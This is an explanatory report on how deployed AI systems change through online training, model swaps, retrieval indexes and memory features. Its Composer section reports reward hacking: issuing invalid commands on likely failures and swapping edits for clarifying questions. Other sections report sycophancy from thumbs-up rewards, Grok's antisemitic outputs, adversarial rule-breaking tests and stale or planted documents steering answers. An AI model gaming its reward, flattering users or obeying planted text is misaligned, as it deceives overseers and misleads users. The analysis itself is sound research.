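Whether OpenAI may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. Training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. It is off by default for business products and for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

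Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the company's current policy on training models with users' chats as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic previously trained on these chats only if users turned the setting on. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to choose by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude, but the new terms allow training unless a user switches it off. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, so a chat from this month could help train a model in 2031.

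Google links training to a setting called Keep Activity, which Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains.

| Company | Training on personal accounts | Business customers | What opting out doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | Off unless the customer opts in | Earlier conversations, and any conversation the user rates |
| Anthropic | On unless the user switches it off | The consumer terms don't apply | Some content that Anthropic may still process |
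| Google | On while Keep Activity is on | Work and school accounts may have different terms | Feedback, along with the last 24 hours of chats |

These terms allow the companies to train on conversations but don't specify what share of conversations ends up in a training set. That share could be very small.

### From conversations to a new version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used people's conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to improve the models behind them. After each release, the system logs millions of conversations. Software filters them for privacy and safety, discards near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones don't dominate. Annotators then compare pairs of answers or rewrite bad ones. Engineers use these judgements to train reward models, which score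 answers, and use the scores to train a new chat model. They then test the new model for seven days on randomly chosen users.

Users mostly supplied the questions, and the main reward came from the annotators' preferences among answers. Nie and colleagues tried to learn from five kinds of user behaviour, including emoji reactions and whether a person replied within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, and the engineers used only two of them, replies and thumbs-up reactions, to help select training examples.

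The engineers produced 15 versions and released eight of them to the public, starting on July 29, 2024. Seven of the eight met the goal of increasing engagement, though a model can become more engaging without becoming more accurate. A new version reached the public every five to eight weeks on average, depending on whether the period ends in April 2025, which the paper gives as the end of the deployments, or in September 2025, which it gives as the end of the project.

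Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that most providers released a new model only every few months. Named releases have become more frequent since then. In March 2026 Elon Musk confirmed that xAI's Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post by the vendor BASENOR. These upgrades could have changed the model's weights, its instructions or both.

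### Obstacles to updating weights for each user

Providers serve many people from one copy of a model's weights. A server reads the weights from memory once and applies them to many requests at the same time, which makes each answer much cheaper. Giving each user a separate set of weights would end that sharing and require far more storage. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, occupies a terabyte, so copies for a million users would need a million terabytes.

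A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces this problem. It freezes the main weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds on top. For one table of weights W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. B could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they would contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A server can then use the same large weights for everyone and run only the adapters separately. Transformer reports that Google already lets business customers tune Gemini with LoRA, although the customer decides when.

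A harder problem is that one person provides very little data. Someone who corrects a chatbot five times a day makes about 1,800 corrections a year, spread across many subjects. By contrast, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for each update of its Composer model and still finds the signal noisy.

Pooling everyone's feedback provides enough data, but a group that sends thousands of dishonest ratings could change the model for all users. Personal adapters would limit the damage to the attacker's own model, but the provider would have a million slightly different models to test. Forgetting is a problem with both approaches, and Transformer cites some evidence that it gets worse in larger language models.

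Retraining every few months avoids most of these problems because the provider can filter the data, mix in older examples and test one model thoroughly before releasing it to everybody.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Each acceptance or rejection is a small piece of feedback that arrives within seconds.

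To show fewer unwanted suggestions, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor changed the model's weights with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely if they have earned a high reward. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used a separate filter in 2022, a logistic regression with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%.

Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

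0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion.

Nobody has to tell the model what *p* is. Suppose that in a certain situation it shows a suggestion with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ stands in for all its weights. Its average reward is q(p − 0.25), and the slope of that reward with respect to θ is

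q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

With *q* at 50% and *p* at 10%, the slope is 0.25 × −0.15, or about −0.04. Training therefore lowers θ, so the model shows this suggestion less often. In practice, the software estimates the slope from many accepted and rejected suggestions.

The estimate is only right for the model that made the suggestions, and after an update the old records describe a model no longer in use. Cursor therefore has to release each checkpoint to users before it can collect data for the next step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day with some 25 to 33 million requests in each. Cursor updates this quickly mainly because its training method needs data from the current model, whereas video feeds update quickly to keep up with new content.

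The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether an engineer approves each checkpoint. Tab's training meets the strict definition of online learning if nobody does, and is otherwise extremely fast retraining.

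### Composer and reward hacking

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor has released an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. The software collects user responses to the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

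In live comparisons, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. The first gain is modest, since a survival rate of 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long the comparisons ran.

Cursor's Composer model twice learned to collect better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, Cursor's software threw away any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since these examples never earned a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

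The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

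Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users complain when a model doesn't do the job. That is plausible for broken commands but less convincing for the clarifying questions, which could look sensible to each user who received one. The problem was visible only in the totals, and Cursor found it because somebody was tracking the right one.

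Live feedback is also only one stage in Composer's training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published, trained it further on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real editor. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, and its successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

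Faster updates may also become harder as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users currently respond within about an hour. If a model worked alone for most of a day before anyone looked at the result, a five-hour update cycle would end before the feedback arrived.

### Other coding assistants

GitHub Copilot's engineers have a similar product and similar amounts of feedback, but they release new models much less often. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how they replaced three models with one in two stages. They did 208 reinforcement learning runs and tested 24 candidates on live users, and each stage produced one model they judged good enough to ship. During training, another language model graded the suggestions to provide the reward. Users' reactions influenced the engineers' choice of candidate, which is a much weaker form of learning from use.

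Some of their results also suggest that frequent automatic releases are risky. Checkpoints saved close together in the same training run could differ by several points on a 19-point test of known failures. A system that automatically released a new checkpoint every few hours would sometimes release a bad one unless its tests were good. The engineers also compared scores on their offline tests with results from live users, and found no statistically significant association after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most comparisons had only eight to ten experiments per stage, so the engineers could easily have missed a real association.

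Tencent Cloud has trained a code-completion model on its users' corrections. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, start from the idea that a programmer who gets a bad suggestion will usually fix it. Suppose the model proposes

total = price × quantity

and the programmer changes this to

total = price × quantity × (1 − discount)

The software waits until the programmer moves on, then takes whatever is now in the gap. A second language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and the result becomes the answer the first model should have given. This is more informative than a rejection, which shows that the model was wrong but not what would have been right.

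Users accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. This is good evidence that corrections are useful training data. But a company that retrained twice a year could use the same corrections, so the result doesn't show that a model needs to update while in use.

### Different behaviour under the same name

Providers can replace a chatbot's model without changing its name. This is a simpler explanation for the changes that users often notice and attribute to learning. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Developers who use an API can often choose either a dated version, which is supposed to stay fixed, or a general name, which the provider points to a newer model from time to time.

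Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this problem widely known in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that couldn't identify primes would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, the fall was smaller, from 84% to 51%. The study is still good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed in three months, but its first result greatly exaggerated the loss of ability.

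User feedback contributed to one of the best-known failures. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Since the update combined several changes, the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

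Before the full rollback, OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the model's instructions, which is much faster than replacing the weights. Because instructions can be changed so quickly, they are also a common source of sudden problems. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts. The programmer Willison notes that Grok's account posted an explanation attributing them to instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That line was missing from xAI's published history of instructions. Béchard (2025) reports in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that xAI attributed a series of offensive outputs, including antisemitic ones, to unauthorised manipulations. Outsiders couldn't check either explanation against a complete record.

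Faults in the systems that run a model can also change its answers. In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three such faults. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another sometimes made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic fixed these problems without retraining the model.

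The software around a model can also change how users respond to it. When GitHub tested its final Copilot model on its own, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the previous system. After engineers changed how the editor processed and displayed suggestions, without changing the model's weights, users dismissed 10% fewer. Neither figure is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures in each test, so chance may explain part of the difference. In another comparison with unchanged weights, not repeating suggestions that users had ignored cut dismissals by 22%.

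### Detecting a silent change

Complaints are a poor way to detect such changes. GitHub surveyed employees who had used the new Copilot model for a week, and 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference in quality. People can also perceive a decline when the model hasn't changed, for example because they have started giving it harder tasks.

A more reliable method is to send the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers. This takes many questions because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a developer needs about 1,250 answers before the change and another 1,250 after it to distinguish a fall to 75% from chance at three standard errors.

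Some providers also return the probability of each possible next word. By comparing these probabilities, a developer can detect much smaller changes with far fewer requests. However, the probabilities can vary slightly between machines even when the weights are identical, and the developer can't tell from a shift in them whether the answers got worse.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), statistically compared whole answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the original models, whose weights are public. They found that 11 services gave answers with a different distribution from the originals. This kind of test is harder for a model such as Claude or GPT, because customers have no original to compare it with and can only compare this month's answers with last month's.

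### How many teams train weights at all

A company that builds a product on a language model could avoid unexpected changes by its provider by training and running its own weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen teams (70%) used existing models without any further training. Five fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples, and three of those did so only for certain clients. The remaining team used models trained with reinforcement learning.

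The 70% comes from these interviews with 20 teams, not from the study's larger survey of 86 deployed systems. Sampling error alone would allow a true share of roughly 48% to 85%. The researchers also started with contacts at large technology companies, which may be better able than most to train a model.

Teams avoided fine-tuning partly because providers keep releasing new models. A team that tunes one version has to pay to tune again when the next arrives, but it can usually adapt written instructions for less money. Even without tuning, a new model can break a product that depends on the old one's behavior, so one team kept older models running alongside the new ones.

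Fine-tuning also doesn't make a system learn from use. A team can tune a model once on last year's support tickets, then leave it unchanged. One of the healthcare teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a contract that barred its model provider from training on patients' data, so conversations with that system couldn't improve the provider's later models either.

### Research on models that keep learning

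Much of the 2026 research on continual learning does not change the model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for language-model agents as using experience to update the model's weights, information stored outside the model, or both. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 with methods that save earlier conversations or keep notes.

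Other researchers try to combine the two kinds of learning. Google's Titans design keeps the core model frozen during use while a small memory module updates its own weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, describes a method that changes a model's instructions quickly and its weights slowly, so that details of the current task don't have to go into the weights. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the data required when training the weights alone. The model also stayed closer to its starting point, which reduced forgetting.

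*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a chatbot that trains while it is in use. Its software stores the model's recent conversations, uses one processor to train a LoRA adapter on them, and loads the new adapter into the live model, which runs on another processor. The paper tests this system on 100 scenarios in which a second language model tries to talk the first into breaking its rules and adapts its attacks as the first improves. The untrained model kept to the rules 27% of the time. The best training method raised this to 75%, compared with 24% for a frozen model with past examples added to its input.

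Reusing stored conversations made a large difference. With one of the weaker training methods, performance improved as the software kept each conversation for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then the conversations came from a much older version of the model. Cursor releases new checkpoints so often because of the same problem.

CLaaS is a prototype. Its model has eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and its users were simulated by another program. It also relied on software that checked whether the model had followed its rules, and most chatbot conversations have no such check.

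## What changes when a system looks up new documents?

A company can change its chatbot's answers the same day, without training anything, by changing the documents the chatbot looks up. Engineers call this kind of lookup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose the phone shop puts a chatbot on its website, using an outside provider's language model with frozen weights. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. The chatbot finds and uses that policy in five steps:

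1. Software splits each of the shop's documents into passages.
2. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The software stores the vectors and the text in an index, a database built to find similar vectors quickly.
4. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and finds the nearest passages.
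5. It places those passages in the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. A customer asks, "Can I return headphones I bought 40 days ago?" Suppose the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a refund passage's is (0.9, 0.5) and a delivery passage's is (0.2, 0.9). The question's similarity is 0.99 to the refund passage and 0.76 to the delivery passage. The software picks the refund passage, and the chatbot tells the customer that it's too late to return the headphones.

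At noon the shop extends the limit to 60 days and updates the index. The next customer who asks the same question can return the headphones, although the model's weights have not changed. If the shop had changed its public web page but not the index, the chatbot would still refuse the return.

Leaving both versions in the index is a worse mistake. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses a policy that changes from 30 to 60 days, and notes that both versions are almost equally similar to the question. If the new passage's vector is (0.9, 0.52), its similarity is 0.993, against 0.991 for the old one, so the old policy could rank first for a slightly different question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends deleting all of a changed document's passages before adding the new ones. It also recommends storing a version number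 with each passage, so engineers can restore an earlier text or find out which version the model used.

In this simple design, the language model does not help choose the passages. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) contrasts it with agentic RAG, in which the model decides what to look up and may search databases or the web. Once the shop's chatbot searches the web, the shop no longer controls which documents the chatbot reads.

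### How many systems use retrieval?

The best academic figures come from Pan and colleagues. Nine of the 20 teams they interviewed had built elaborate agentic RAG pipelines. The true share could be between 26% and 66% based on sampling error alone, and the nine may not include teams with simpler retrieval. In the same study's survey, about 90% of up to 29 deployed systems took in information from databases, but this would include an agent that only checks a customer's account balance, so it is too broad a measure of document retrieval. Confidential data was retrieved by 69% of systems and lasting public data by 35%, so most of what they look up probably belongs to the company or its customers.

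Industry surveys are larger but less careful about who takes part. The software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Of those who answered the question, 49% used retrieval to adapt or improve their product's behaviour, compared with 80% who edited prompts and 26% who fine-tuned a model. A year earlier, *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) found that 70% of respondents used RAG "in some form". Retrieval probably hasn't become that much less common. The two surveys reached different people, and an engineer whose product searches documents may not think of this as adapting the model's behaviour.

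EU law requires OpenAI to publish a count of people using ChatGPT's live web search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 30, 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the figure disclosed in October 2025 as 120.4 million, so the number rose by 54% in about a year. These figures don't show what share of ChatGPT's answers relied on a search, and OpenAI warns against using its figure for anything but legal compliance.

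### How often do companies refresh an index?

There is very little evidence on how often deployed systems update the documents they look up. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 practitioners, three of whom had chosen RAG partly because its documents are easy to update. But the study gives no refresh rates, and 12 of the 13 systems had not reached full deployment. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) claims that current systems are designed for documents that rarely change, but it doesn't measure how often companies update them.

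Two engineering papers describe daily schedules. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) presents a system that answers questions from a company's financial tables, about half of which change every day. Every midnight, the system rebuilds an index of the most common values in each table, which helps it find the right table. If a table changes at a random time of day, this index is out of date for 12 hours on average. The system updates its indexes of table and column descriptions only when those descriptions change. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system at a scientific facility that also updates daily but processes only new or changed records, which keeps the work proportional to the day's changes rather than the size of the whole collection.

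The technology allows much faster updates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a new passage usually becomes searchable within seconds to minutes. In tests for *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a document's record and its vector were inconsistent for only 3.54 milliseconds on average. How current an answer is therefore depends mostly on when a person or a scheduled program starts the update.

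Brehme and colleagues call a system's ability to keep its documents up to date "continuous learning", although the model can stay frozen. They recommend fully re-evaluating the system whenever the documents change. Eight of the 13 practitioners in their study evaluated their systems mainly by hand, which would be hard to repeat after every nightly update.

### Skills and habits

Retrieval works well for single facts, such as a refund limit, but skills are harder to supply in a document. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 1,899 tasks along with texts that contained the knowledge needed to solve them, such as an unfamiliar set of rules to apply. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.1, so this figure is no longer a good estimate of what the leading models can do.

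The score may also understate how well the models did. The benchmark has about 17 grading criteria per task. If a task counts as solved only when an answer meets all of them, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve about 24% of tasks, assuming its errors were independent. Still, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods of supplying the text on the same benchmark and found limited gains over putting the full text in the input.

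Some expertise is also difficult to write down. Gradient Flow describes know-how that exists mainly in examples, corrections and subtle judgements, and warns that a system can collect documents for 500 days without getting any better. An experienced employee at the phone shop may recognise a dishonest refund claim from details that no policy mentions. A model may also keep its habits, such as giving in to persistent customers, after reading a stricter policy.

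### When a document contradicts the weights

Retrieval can also fail if the model relies on what it learned in training instead of the document. Early experiments gave different estimates of how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. If someone changes only the director's name in an article about a film, the rest of the article still fits the real director, and the model can detect the mismatch.

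Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each model received one confident false sentence under different conditions.

| What the model received | How often it followed the false sentence |
|---|---|
| The sentence and the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 99.1%; GPT-5.5: 98.4%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 97.6% |
| Its own earlier answer, then the sentence and the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 85.1%; GPT-5.5: 84.0% |
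| The same sentence, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% to 71%, depending on the model |

When a model had already given its own answer, it was less likely to follow a false sentence about a well-known fact than about an obscure one. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of questions about the least-read subjects on Wikipedia, but on 53.8% of questions about the most-read. This is a problem for a company whose new policy contradicts something well known, though few refund policies are well known enough for this to matter.

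Facts that change over time may be a bigger problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which contextual information was less likely to change models' answers about changeable or disputed facts, which are often what retrieval is supposed to update. But the relationship was weak. Jeripity Venkata gives a correlation of −0.27, which would account for about 7% of the variation.

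Telling a model to rely only on the document doesn't fully solve this either. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models supposed to use only the supplied text still did worse when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

### Outdated documents

Because models readily follow documents, an out-of-date document can mislead them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. For example, an older legal text may state that US judges should defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, a doctrine the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

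The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then gave it one outdated document. With a neutrally worded prompt, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document, an instruction companies often include to stop a chatbot from making things up. Current documents did not cause this problem, as models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials.

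Outdated documents could also mislead models that were more accurate on their own. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but in a stress test one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In another experiment, models sometimes identified a document as possibly outdated but still based their answers on it.

Putting a date on each document barely helped. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 documents and changed only the current date given to the model, so that the guidance was either still valid or already replaced. The models barely changed their answers. When the input also specified when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. The phone shop should therefore delete its old policy or, if it has to keep it for earlier purchases, add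 a sentence such as "This limit does not apply to purchases after June 1."

Software can also filter out old passages before they reach the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make outdated documents rank higher. *HoH* (2025) found that one date-aware method removed outdated passages effectively but also discarded many relevant ones.

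Retrieval systems seem to give fewer outdated answers when they track which facts are still valid. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval gave outdated answers to 15% to 40% of questions involving contradictory facts about changing software, while a system that tracked validity did so for 0% to 3%. Judging by the percentages, each test set seems to have had only 20 or 30 questions, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

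### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok made antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the posts were partly a response to other people's posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

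According to the explanation quoted by Willison, the causes included the line about political correctness and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to copy earlier posts in the same thread. By this account, the update changed how Grok responded to users' posts, which it could already access, so the same instructions might have produced a polite reply in a polite thread. The copying may not be the whole cause, since Fortune (2025) reports that xAI had also told Grok that week not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate.

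A second problem, which xAI described on July 15, shows more clearly how new content can change an answer. When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the searches found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Grok's earlier behaviour had become a source for its later answers without xAI having to train a model on it. Other people can also plant documents to influence a system's answers, especially if it searches the open web.

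Grok 4 also tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users reproduced this, although Grok's published instructions didn't call for it. New posts by Musk could change what Grok found, but they didn't explain why it searched for them. xAI edited the instructions to require independent analysis and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

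## What do memory features change, and how widely are they used?

Some of the text a chatbot looks up comes from its user's earlier conversations. Suppose a customer tells a phone shop's chatbot in March that she wears hearing aids, and the software saves a note. When she asks about headphones in June, the software adds the note to the model's input, and she gets suggestions that work with hearing aids. The model's weights haven't changed since March. Unlike a new refund policy, the note affects only her answers, and nobody at the shop wrote or approved it.

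### Notes, searches, summaries and files

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature, saved memories, in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Gemini keeps a similar list, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Remember that I don't own a car."

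Software can also write notes without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves notes by topic during a chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation.

Paying Claude users can ask about an earlier conversation, and the software retrieves it without needing notes. The retrieved text may include both an old mistake and the user's correction, whereas a one-line note could leave out the correction.

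In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many of a user's conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT has stored about the user. After a trip, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Claude's older memory used a summary that the software updated every 24 hours.

Coding agents often keep their instructions in files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention a command in Codex, the company's coding agent, that drafts AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions such as how to run the project's tests. Codex can also record a user demonstrating a task and turn the recording into a skill, a reusable set of instructions. A team may share such files, so one wrong line can mislead everyone's agent, but anyone on the team can read and fix it. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*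 reports that Claude's chat shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but not with Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Design | Stored content | When it enters the input | How to see or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the user requests | Facts and preferences | In later chats, when relevant | A list in the settings |
| Notes the software writes | Facts, preferences and inferences | In later chats, when relevant | The same list, if the user thinks to look |
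| Search over past chats | The conversations themselves | When the user asks, or when the software finds an old chat relevant | The chat history |
| Background summary | A rewritten account of many chats | When relevant, or in Claude's older version at the start of every chat outside a project | A summary page, which may leave details out |
| Agent files | Project instructions and procedures | Usually at the start of a task, or when the task needs a skill | Open the file and edit or delete it |

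Deleting a note doesn't always remove the information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. Claude's older memory dropped information when a user deleted the conversation behind it, but the current version keeps the note until the user deletes it as well. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, employees can delete memories drawn from their chat history by turning off a setting. If they turn it back on within 30 days, Microsoft restores the memories.

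### Who has memory at the end of 2026

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all have memory features, which are generally on by default for personal accounts outside Europe. Anthropic states its defaults clearly. OpenAI's help page explains how to switch memory on and off but doesn't give the default for personal accounts, so the ChatGPT entry relies on All Things How, a how-to site that described the 2025 rollout. The entry for personal Copilot accounts comes from a user forum's guide, *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*.

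| Assistant | Personal accounts | Work accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for logged-in free users, except in the EU, the UK and a few other European countries, where they must turn it on | The newest version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces until an administrator allows it |
| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max plans | Off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on |
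| Gemini | Use of past chats is on; use of data from other Google apps is off until the user opts in | Data from other Google apps was unavailable to work and school accounts in March 2026 |
| Copilot | On | The control that lets employees use memory is on |

OpenAI began releasing a new version of its dreaming memory feature to paying users in the United States on June 4, 2026. The company had cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to include them, but on June 12 it was still extending the release across plans and countries.

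Gemini began using past chats automatically in selected countries on August 13, 2025, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that Europe would follow within weeks. Google also announced the setting for all users in Canada. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, adds information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history for users who opt in. It became free for everyone in the United States in March 2026, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) reports that Google expanded it to most other countries outside Europe the following month.

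Some of these features have reached workplaces more slowly. Microsoft planned the general release of personalisation from chat history in Microsoft 365 Copilot for January 2026, then moved the start to mid-September, with completion expected by late October.

### How many people actually use it?

The companies publish very little about how widely people use memory. OpenAI refers to applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users", but an account can have memory switched on and contain no saved notes. ChatGPT also adds personal context only when it is likely to improve the response, so a user with many notes may still get mostly answers that don't draw on them.

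The best evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied ChatGPT records shared by 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. It found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the users (81%). Only 25 (31%) had ever asked ChatGPT to save, change or forget something.

Given sampling error alone, the true share with at least one memory entry could be about 71% to 88%. The share among all ChatGPT users is probably lower, because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and people who use ChatGPT less give it much less to save.

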